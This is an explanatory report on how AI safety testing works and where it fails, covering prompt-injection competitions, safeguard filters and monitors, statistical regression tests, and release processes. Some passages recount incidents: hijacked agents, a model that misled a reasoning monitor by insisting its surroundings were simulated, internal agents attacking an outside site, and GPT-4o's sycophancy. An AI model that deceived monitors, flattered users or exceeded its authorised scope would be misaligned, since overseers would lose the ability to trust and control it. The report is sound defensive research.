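Attackers in the Gray Swan prompt injection competition still hijacked agents newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply across the 13 models, and that more capable models were not consistently more resistant. A buyer therefore can't infer an agent's resistance from its general ability.

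CAISI also found that attacks written for more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. The replays between GPT-5.4 and Gemini in *Adaptive Adversaries* showed the same pattern. A benchmark made from attacks on less resistant models will therefore make more resistant ones look safer than they are.

Finished products are vulnerable too. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic responded that the product was working as designed. A researcher who counts this outcome as a hijacking will report a higher failure rate for the same product than a developer who counts it as intended behaviour.

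### When the product is safer than its model

Added safeguards can also make a product much safer than a test of its model suggests. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the models ran without the filters that Anthropic ships with its products, which is normal in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic later checked the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them. The filters in Claude Code's auto mode, which stop dangerous actions when the agent works unsupervised, would have blocked two.

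A system that filters its model's actions can be safe in a case where the model fails, because the filter can still block a harmful action that the model attempts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that Anthropic uses in its own test environments. The filter looks for attempts to escape the environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

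The arithmetic favours layers of this kind. If a is the share of runs in which the agent attempts a harmful action, and m is the share of those attempts that the safeguards miss, then

harm rate = a × m

If a model attempts a harmful action in 2% of runs and a filter misses 10% of those attempts, the model does harm in 0.2% of runs. Adding a second filter that also misses 10% lowers the rate to 0.02% if the two filters' mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 0.2% if both filters miss the same attempts.

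Shared mistakes are a realistic concern. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Multiplying the two filters' average miss rates would underestimate the risk in a case like this.

A clearer prompt can also be a safeguard, though its effect again depends on the model. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, but the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

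An obvious weakness of these safeguard checks is that Anthropic ran them on incidents it already knew about. It has also built a tool that blocked every case described in its October report, but it may have designed the tool with those cases in mind. Anthropic seems to agree that these tests are not enough, since it has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

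A test of the bare model is still useful to anyone who wants to know what happens if the safeguards fail or someone runs the model without them. A product's users need to know the failure rate with the safeguards on. If a company publishes only one of these results, the other group has to guess the one it needs.

### A system that changes after the test

Even a thorough test of the complete product applies only to the version tested. Developers replace models, rewrite system messages and connect new tools. An agent with memory can change even if developers change nothing. If it saves a false note about a customer this week, it may treat that customer differently next week.

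Some future systems may also change their weights while people use them, which is known as continual learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, examines this possibility. Today, a developer normally trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. With continual learning, the model would keep adjusting its weights in response to its users, so after six months they would no longer be using the model that testers examined.

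Oxford AIGI gives the example of a programming assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that giving in after an objection usually pleases people, so it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. If its failure rate on harmful requests was 1% before release and grew by a tenth every week, it would reach about 12% after six months, while the pre-release report would still list 1%.

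Learned behaviour is also harder to undo than a bad entry in an agent's memory. An operator can delete a false note or a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one learned pattern from a model's weights. The effects of safety training are stored in those same weights, so new learning could overwrite them.

Oxford AIGI suggests that regulators could require a new test whenever a model drifts too far from the version that passed. "Too far" is hard to define, because a small change in the weights might matter much more than a large one. Other suggestions are to log what the model learns, or to build models in which the parts responsible for safe behaviour stay fixed while the rest learns. Researchers might also monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals, but their current methods describe a model that isn't changing. Oxford AIGI acknowledges that none of these measures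 is fully developed.

A model that learns from every conversation would also learn from frequent tests, and it might become better at passing them without becoming safer. Testers could avoid this by copying the current weights and testing the copy with learning switched off. But they would need the developer's continued cooperation, and each result would apply only to the model as it was when they copied it.

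For now, scores go out of date more because of ordinary updates than because of continual learning. Claude Fable 5, for example, received new safeguards within weeks in the summer of 2026 but kept its name. A developer knows when it makes such an update and can run the same tests before and after. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI wrote that leading models did not learn continually at scale and probably would not for some time.

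## Why do cheap static checks still catch regressions?

Telling whether an update made a model worse is much easier than telling whether the model is safe, because many of a benchmark's errors affect both versions' scores about equally.

Take the judge from the earlier example, which flags 2% of harmless replies and misses 25% of harmful ones. If the true failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the measured rate rises from 3.5% to 4.9%. The false alarms add almost the same amount to each, so most of the true rise is still visible:

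change in measured rate = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − m − f)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the true failure rates of the two versions, and m and f are again the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate. With this judge, the measured change is 73% of the true change, and it is zero when the true change is zero. For the same reason, unrepresentative prompts distort a comparison less than they distort a single score. If the prompts are much harder than ordinary requests, both versions will look worse than they are, but a marked rise in failures still suggests that something has changed.

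### Counting only the prompts that changed

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The old version fails on 20 of them and the new version on 40:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 955 | 25 |
| **Old version fails** | 5 | 15 |

The two versions had the same result on 970 prompts, which therefore don't help to show which version is better. The standard method for such paired results, McNemar's test, uses only the items on which the two models disagree, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. If the update had made no difference to safety, about half of the 30 changes would have gone each way. With b newly failing prompts and c newly passing ones, the test statistic is

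z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = (25 − 5) ÷ √30 ≈ 3.7

A value above about 2 or below about -2 is the usual sign of a real difference. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tests.

Someone who knew only the totals would have to treat the two runs as independent. That gives a z of about 2.6, which would happen by chance about once in 110 tests. The 15 shared failures explain the gap, because the independent calculation counts each of them twice in the roughly 20 + 40 = 60 under the square root. Removing both counts leaves 30.

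When the change is smaller, pairing can determine whether it is detected. If 12 prompts newly fail and 2 newly pass, failures rise from 20 to 30. A paired test gives a z of 2.7, while a test that treats the two runs as independent gives 1.4, which most people would attribute to chance.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard of capability tests. Pairing cut the number of items needed to detect the same gap by a median factor of 2.15. By the same formula, a developer who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 4% in the example would need about 580 prompts with pairing and 1,140 without. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small for the leaderboard to detect reliably.

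### Random replies and false alarms

A model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next without any update. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, the judge's verdict changed at least once on 18–28% of the prompts. Even at temperature zero, where a model should give nearly the same reply each time, the verdict changed across the five seeds on 5–12% of the prompts, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

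Some of the 30 results that changed in the example could therefore have changed at random. Random changes tend to go both ways equally, so they are more likely to hide a small regression than to look like a large one. A developer can estimate how many to expect by running the old version twice and counting the prompts whose results differ.

Repeated runs reduce this noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes the noise from a model's varying answers, which averaging reduces, from the noise in the choice of questions, which it doesn't. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test could detect a difference between two models only if it was at least about 11 percentage points. A paired test, which compares the models problem by problem, lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem lowered it to between 2 and 4.

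With repeated runs, the developer first calculates each prompt's failure rate under both versions and takes the difference, d. The test statistic is then

z = average of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √N)

where N is the number of prompts, not the number of replies. Ten replies to each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent results, because a badly chosen prompt affects all ten of its replies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for planning such a test that takes into account the number of replies per prompt.

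The number of repeats needed depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Testing at zero requires fewer repeats, but if the deployed model runs at a higher temperature, the test may miss failures that users will see.

All the other settings have to stay fixed too, or the developer has to rerun the old version. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because the earlier runs had used the wrong configuration. It also changed some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions so that readers could compare later models with Astra.

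False alarms become more likely when a developer checks many categories separately. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories of harmful request, with ten prompts in each. If each category independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^44, or about 90%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of categories. With 44 categories, the threshold for each is about 0.1%. The chance that ten random changes all go in the bad direction is 1 in 1,024, so a category would meet the threshold only if all ten of its prompts newly failed, and then only barely. Less strict corrections exist, but none can get much information out of ten prompts. It makes more sense to test the total first, use the categories as hints about where to look, and then run new prompts in any category that looks worse.

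### Regressions that fixed prompts caught

Many companies fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. This can weaken its refusals even when the examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on two datasets of ordinary instructions and tested them on SORRY-Bench. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case. The share rose much less when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content caused most of the increase.

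One model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests after the same training, depending only on the random seed. Testing a finished model can therefore show that this model got worse, but a developer comparing two training recipes has to train several models with each.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data. The average refusal rate across seven benchmarks fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data, by 0.3 to 64.5 percentage points. They also turned a small Llama model into a medical assistant by fine-tuning it on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its accuracy on medical questions held up, so a company that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop.

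The damage is hard to predict from the type of data. According to *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), one medical version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses 59.6 percentage points more often than the model it came from, while another gave them 35.8 points less often. The second version's training data included safety examples.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, can have a similar effect. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while a standard measure of text quality stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the ten were among the 11 combinations that used one of two popular 4-bit methods. Milder compression barely changed the refusal rate.

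A change outside the model's weights can also weaken refusals. Some systems compress a long prompt into a shorter internal form before the model processes it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that this compression weakened refusals, and two standard benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, both detected the drop.

These experiments mostly used small open models and often found very large drops. Updates to commercial models tend to have smaller effects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor on difficult conversations drawn from real use. The figures are the shares of replies that didn't break OpenAI's rules:

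| Category | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.6% | 86.6% | Regression |
| Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% | Regression |
| Graphic violence | 85.2% | 78.1% | Low statistical significance |
| Violent crime | 96.5% | 92.6% | Low statistical significance |
| Non-violent crime | 83.2% | 92.1% | On par or better |
| Hate | 85.1% | 86.8% | On par or better |
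| Extremism | 97.9% | 98.1% | On par or better |
| Biology | 100% | 100% | On par or better |

Fixed prompts revealed a problem, but OpenAI still had to decide how serious it was. It treats a fall of 2.8 points in self-harm as a regression but a fall of 7.1 points in graphic violence as possible noise. This could be reasonable if the self-harm category has many more conversations, but OpenAI doesn't say how many each category has. The self-harm score also fell slightly in simulated conversations that changed in response to the model's replies. A trial with real users showed no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the results differed. It released the model, relying on separate safeguards in ChatGPT to limit sexual content.

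### How ten prompts can stand in for hundreds

A regression test is most useful when a developer can run it after every change. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can make the test much shorter by identifying the most informative questions. A question that every student gets right, for example, doesn't help to rank them.

The theory gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. For a safety benchmark, "ability" means the tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, which is usually a refusal. The chance that a model passes an item is

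P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination determines how quickly the chance changes around that point. Suppose that one model has an ability of 0 and another has an ability of 1:

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Weaker model passes | Stronger model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 3 | 0.5 | 18% | 82% |
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
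| Too easy | 3 | −4 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The information an item provides about a model is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones and P is the model's probability of passing it. For a model with an ability of 0.5, one sharp item provides as much information as 36 blunt ones.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to replies from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. It used the pattern of passes and failures to estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty and discrimination. Within each benchmark, discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items, so the information in an item could vary about a hundredfold.

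An adaptive version of the test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, picks the item that would be most informative at that level, then updates the estimate and picks the next item. About ten items were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, which cut the amount of testing by 97–99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a similar study of six benchmarks, reports about a hundredfold reduction where items varied widely in how well they distinguished between models, and smaller reductions elsewhere.

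This kind of adaptive test only chooses which prewritten prompt to send next, in order to estimate the score that the full static benchmark would have given. Unlike an adaptive attack, it never rewords a request that the model refused, so it doesn't measure what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Much of the saving comes from using fewer prompts. With ten items, choosing them adaptively gave 18–34% less error than choosing them at random on those three benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. The short tests are also imprecise. A fixed set of 25 well-chosen items had a typical error of almost 5 percentage points on refusals. That set would probably catch a drop as large as the medical assistant's, but detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 4% requires the full set.

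The study also gives a reason not to combine all the benchmark scores into one number. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, labeled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Stricter models tended to score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so an update that made a model refuse more of everything could leave the average unchanged.

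The third ability is less certain because it rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that judge replies by matching phrases, so it may partly reflect that judging method. But the separation of AdvBench from HarmBench fits Seth and colleagues' finding that one fine-tuned medical model refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests and only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. A developer who ran only one of the two would have judged the damage very differently depending on which one they ran.

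### A changed model behind the same name

Customers usually access a commercial model through an interface that shows only the model's name. The provider may compress the model, replace it or change the software that runs it without telling them. A customer who has saved earlier results can check for such changes by sending the same prompts again.

One check is to re-estimate the model's ability and compare it with the old value. With 40 items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could distinguish 99.5% of all model pairs on at least one benchmark. The two models in each of the remaining 41 pairs had nearly the same abilities, but their results still differed on a median of 1,052 items.

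A second check therefore compares the replies item by item. McNemar's test uses b − c, the difference between the numbers of results that changed in each direction, to show whether a model has become better or worse. The second check uses b + c, the total number of changed results, so it can reveal a different model even when the score is the same. With 500 items per model, it correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

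They also found that one service's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had changed on 33.6% of the items in two months, when they expected 2.0% from ordinary variation. Interpreting such a change requires that expected figure, because the typical service's own results varied on 25% of the items under the same judge. With a more stable judge on another benchmark, the variation was only 2.8%. Anyone who uses this check has to measure the normal variation first, with the same prompts and judge.

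### When the comparison misses the change

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on the fixed tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

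The trial with users had another weakness. One change in the update rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, which probably made it more agreeable. The trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, so the model could do well in it just by being agreeable.

A static test could have caught the sycophancy if it had included, for example, users who describe a bad plan and ask for approval. More attempts per prompt or a cleverer attacker would not have helped, because nobody was attacking the model. OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests after the incident. By November 2025 its standard tests also covered emotional reliance, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that they showed a slight regression in both new models.

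A specialised product can have the same problem. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assess loans, its refusal rate on general safety prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of replies that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. They also say refusals on these prompts collapsed to zero, which overstates the change because the original model refused only 8.3% of them. Developers can look for such gaps by adding a sample of ordinary traffic to the fixed prompts, as OpenAI did in a pilot for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

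A comparison also loses its value if the developer has trained the new version on the test prompts. This is a particular risk with old jailbreaks, because developers use them both to fix a model and to check the fix. A pass is then useful evidence that the known weakness is still fixed, but it shows little about similar weaknesses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing and searching for new ones with updated attack programs.

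Prompts that are too easy also hide regressions. Suppose a model's ability falls from 2 to 1. On an item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of −2, its chance of passing falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%, and even a hundred such items would probably show no failures. On an item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 1.5, the chance falls from 73% to 27%. GPT-5.3 Instant and its two predecessors all scored 100% in biology, so the prompts in that category may have been too easy to reveal a modest decline. OpenAI had already replaced an older set of prompts because scores on it were close to the maximum. The fair-lending prompts had the opposite problem, since a refusal rate of 8.3% has little room to fall.

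Finally, the comparison fails if the judge changes. When Larsen replaced one judge with another, the share of prompts on which the verdict for Llama 3.1 8B varied fell from 32% to 27.3%, although the replies were the same. A developer who has to change judges should save the old version's replies and have the new judge label them along with the new version's.

Keeping the same judge is not always enough, because an update can change how a model writes. Kadadekar found that compressed models that refused much less often also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, which could cause a judge that looks for stock phrases to mislabel them. If a new style raised the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 3.5%, the measured failure rate would rise by about 1.5 points, as much as it did when the true rate doubled from 2% to 4%. To guard against such errors, Kadadekar had a second language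 model relabel 11,470 results. The two judges agreed on about 90% of them, and all ten hidden regressions remained.

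## How should static and adaptive tests be combined before a release?

A fixed set of prompts can't replace specialists who attack a system, but a developer who changes a product every day can't hire them to test each version. The practical approach is to run the fixed prompts on every version, and to run more expensive tests when the result of a cheaper test or the kind of change warrants them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly separates repeatable benchmarks from interactive red-team exercises in its definitions for biological testing.

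### Four tests in order of cost

The developer first has to write down the threat model and decide what counts as a failure. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend settling this before testing starts, because the line between helpful and harmful code is hard to draw. They score the user's request separately from the model's response, and they also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Their employer, Scale AI, sells this kind of testing, but the advice is sound, because a team that defines failure after seeing the results will be tempted to excuse unfavorable ones.

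The costs below assume 2 cents for each reply and its judgment, and $200 an hour for a specialist.

| Test | Question | Rough cost | What leads to the next test | What a pass lets the developer say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static suite, on every change | Has anything become worse? | $80 for 4,000 replies | The developer picks this version as a release candidate | We found no regression on these prompts at one attempt |
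| Repeated attempts, on each candidate | How fast do failures rise when someone retries? | $318 for 159 requests, 100 times each | A new model, tool, permission or filter, or a steep curve | This attack broke a stated share of requests in 100 attempts, and we forecast a stated share for 1,000 |
| Adaptive test of the full product, before a major release | Can skilled people get past the safeguards? | $16,000 for 80 hours | Release | These testers, with this budget, found no serious break that is still open |
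| Monitoring and retesting, after release | Has the product changed, or the way people attack it? | Staff time all year | An update, an incident, a new public attack or a fixed date sends the product back for testing | We know of no serious open break as of this date |

If the product fails at any point, the developer fixes it and runs the static suite again, because a fix can break something else. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, similarly suggest retesting after a model update, a move into a new field of use, or a new class of attack. They also suggest setting thresholds in advance that automatically start a new assessment or return users to the previous version.

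"Release" should include release to the developer's own staff and agents. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, from an environment that was supposed to be secure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. A developer who saves all adaptive testing for the public launch will be too late to prevent this kind of accident.

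### What stopping at 100 attempts saves

Sending each of 159 requests 100 times takes 15,900 trials, and sending each 1,000 times takes 159,000. A forecasting method such as SABER can estimate the results of the longer run from the shorter one, which takes 90% fewer trials.

At 2 cents a trial, the short runs cost $318 and the long ones $3,180, and before a major release a developer might well pay the difference to avoid relying on a forecast. The saving matters more when the test has to cover many combinations. Testing five attacks on six candidates would cost $9,540 with short runs and $95,400 with long ones. Agents are more expensive to test. At $10 a run, roughly the average in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, testing one attack on one candidate would cost $159,000 with short runs and $1.59 million with long ones. Most developers would have to test fewer tasks as well as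 make fewer attempts.

When SABER's forecasts were wrong, they were usually too low, so a forecast just under the developer's limit is a reason to run the full 1,000 attempts, at least on the most important requests.

### One release, with invented numbers

Suppose a company sells an office assistant that reads a customer's email and documents. Version 8 has a new model and a new tool for sending calendar invitations. The figures in this example are invented.

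The static suite has 3,000 harmful requests, 800 harmless ones and 200 documents with hidden instructions. Version 7 failed on 30 of the harmful requests and version 8 fails on 18. Twelve requests fail in both versions, so version 8 fixes 18 failures and introduces 6. The paired test gives a z of about −2.4, which suggests a real improvement. Refusals of harmless requests barely change, from 26 to 24, and version 8 follows none of the hidden instructions. Based on these results alone, the company would release version 8 as the safer product.

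The company then runs a repeated attack on both versions, using 159 requests and 100 attempts at each, and forecasts the last column:

| | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 1% | 11% | 22% | 37% |
| Version 8 | 0.5% | 9% | 29% | 70% |

Version 8 does better than version 7 up to about 40 attempts and worse after that. With 159 requests, the gap at 100 attempts could be chance, but the forecasts for 1,000 attempts are 33 points apart. The product blocks an account after 20 attempts at the same forbidden goal, so if the block works, version 8 is at least as good as version 7 against anyone with one account. The company goes ahead with the release, but adds the block to the list of things its specialists should attack.

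Two specialists spend 40 hours each on the complete product, with its filters, tools and account limits switched on. They get up to 15 rounds in each of 40 scenarios, and each scenario has a forbidden outcome, such as sending a private file to a stranger. They attack both version 7 and version 8, alternating which comes first so that neither always faces the better-prepared attacker. They succeed in 4 scenarios against version 7 and 15 against version 8.

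Most of the new successful attacks use the calendar tool. A hidden instruction gets the assistant to put private information into an invitation to an outsider. The company wrote its 200 test documents before the tool existed, and none of them contains an instruction to send an invitation. The assistant failed on 0 of the 200, which by the rule of three put its failure rate below about 1.5%, but only for documents like those. It failed in 38% of scenarios against people who knew about the tool and could adapt.

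The specialists also get past the account block by opening new accounts. Five accounts give them 100 attempts, and by then version 8 has lost its advantage.

The company now requires a person's approval for any invitation to an outsider, and a verified payment method for each account. It reruns the static suite, then gives the specialists another 20 hours and tells them how the fixes work, since a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once someone guesses how it works. They succeed in 2 of the 40 scenarios. Both times, a colleague learns the title of a meeting, but no information leaves the customer's company.

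The process costs about $20,800: $160 for two runs of the static suite, $636 for the repeated attempts and $20,000 for the specialists. The company can report that the specialists succeeded in 2 of 40 scenarios after 20 hours on the corrected version, and describe what they obtained. It can't say that 5% of attacks will succeed, because the specialists didn't draw the scenarios at random from real attacks.

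After release, the company adds the 15 successful attacks to the static suite so that it can detect whether a later update makes the system vulnerable to them again. Gray Swan does something similar on a larger scale, using attacks from its public competitions in its tests. It keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

The company also reads a random sample of 2,000 conversations a week, which will reveal common failures but not rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, a week's sample has only about an 18% chance of containing a case. For rare failures, the company needs alarms on risky actions, reports from users, and outsiders who test the live product. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid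 and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*).

### Three ways to report the result

MLCommons reports a Resilience Gap, the fall in a system's safety score when testers add jailbreak techniques to the same requests:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 percentage points for the 39 text models in its October 2025 draft benchmark, and 25.27 points for five models that also take images. The draft text test used 1,200 requests from MLCommons' public practice set, so a developer may have trained on them. The ready-made attacks included role-play and translation into a rare language.

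The same judge labels both sets of replies, so its false alarms largely cancel, as they do between two versions of a model. But some attacks disguise the reply as well as the request. The judge from earlier flags 2% of harmless replies and misses 25% of harmful ones. If the true failure rate rises from 1% to 21% under attack, the measured gap is 14.6 points. If the disguise makes the judge miss 60% of harmful replies under attack, the measured gap falls to about 7 points, and the system looks twice as resilient. MLCommons (2026), which describes a method for building jailbreak benchmarks, recommends checking the judge on each family of attacks because an overall accuracy figure can hide high miss rates on particular attacks.

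The gap between the two scores can also mislead on its own. A system that falls from 99% safe to 79% has a larger gap than one that falls from 60% to 50%, although it is safer in both conditions. MLCommons avoids this problem by publishing both scores with the gap. Averaging over attacks is less defensible, because it can hide an attack that always works. If one of ten attacks always works and the other nine never do, the average failure rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows the working attack succeeds every time. A buyer should check the failure rate for the worst attack as well as the average.

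A curve of attack success against number of attempts gives more information about persistent attackers than a single rate does. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported prompt-injection success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. Three points are enough to show whether the curve is still climbing, and they take little space to report. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Instant instead gave one rate per category for its disallowed-content tests, which suits a comparison with the previous version but doesn't show the effect of repeated attempts. Gray Swan's tracker lists a rate of 6.2% for biological misuse of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, also for a single attempt.

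Neither format shows how much harm a successful attack could do. Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 at the start of July 2026, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
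- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

The sum of the scores sets a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if no fix is available soon, but may not lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it stays at CJS-0 and the scoring stops.

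This last rule makes the grade depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry scale for grading jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the scale uses capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and compares it with CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four. A common scale would help developers and governments decide which jailbreak to deal with first, but it can't replace a success rate. A critical jailbreak that took testers a year to find supports a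 different conclusion about the safeguards than one that took an hour.

### What a report needs to contain

Each item below changed a result in at least one experiment or incident described earlier. The right-hand column shows the entries for the invented office assistant.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Entry for version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Claude Fable 5 received new safeguards but kept its name | Version 8.1, with the approval rule |
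| Safeguards on or off | Filters would have blocked actions that the bare model took | All on |
| Threat model | An attack may need skill or access that most people lack | Skilled outsider who can send the customer a document |
| Attacker's budget | More attempts or better attackers find more failures | 20 expert hours, up to 15 rounds per scenario |
| System's budget | Reasoning and token limits change what a model does | Normal product settings, 200,000 tokens per task |
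| Judge | Two judges can give very different rates for the same replies | Program checks the action, and a person reviews each success |
| Uncertainty | A small test can't support a precise rate | 2 of 40, 95% interval about 1% to 17%, for similar scenarios only |
| Date | Attacks get cheaper and products change | Week of the test, with the date of the next one |

Goel and colleagues propose a longer list for auditors, which includes the random seeds, the judge's settings, hardware details, and a log of every prompt and reply with digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. They designed the list for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, so it also includes the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed the results. An auditor needs these records to check or repeat a test. A customer doesn't need most of them but does need to know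 the attacker's budget, for which the list has no separate entry.

### What official guidance asks for

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation drew four lessons from its agent-hijacking tests in January 2025. Testers should keep extending shared test sets, adapt attacks to each new system, report results for each type of harm as well as the average, and measure success over repeated attempts. A developer who applied all four would follow roughly the sequence above.

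The newer American framework is harder to assess. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Hiscott and colleagues write, however, that the government is not publishing the framework. Secrecy may keep developers from training to the test, but it also means outsiders can't tell which budget the testers allowed when a model passes. A test of hacking ability measures what a model could do for an attacker, so a separate test must measure whether the safeguards would stop that attacker.

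The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers of the most capable models should run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points during development and complete a full risk assessment before release. METR (2025) drew mainly on that chapter for a sample developer framework, which covers identifying and analysing risks, deciding which are acceptable, arranging independent assessments before and after release, and reporting serious incidents by set deadlines. The Code does not fix how many attempts a simulated attacker should get, so two developers could follow it and still publish results that can't be compared.

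### Is adaptive testing worth its price?

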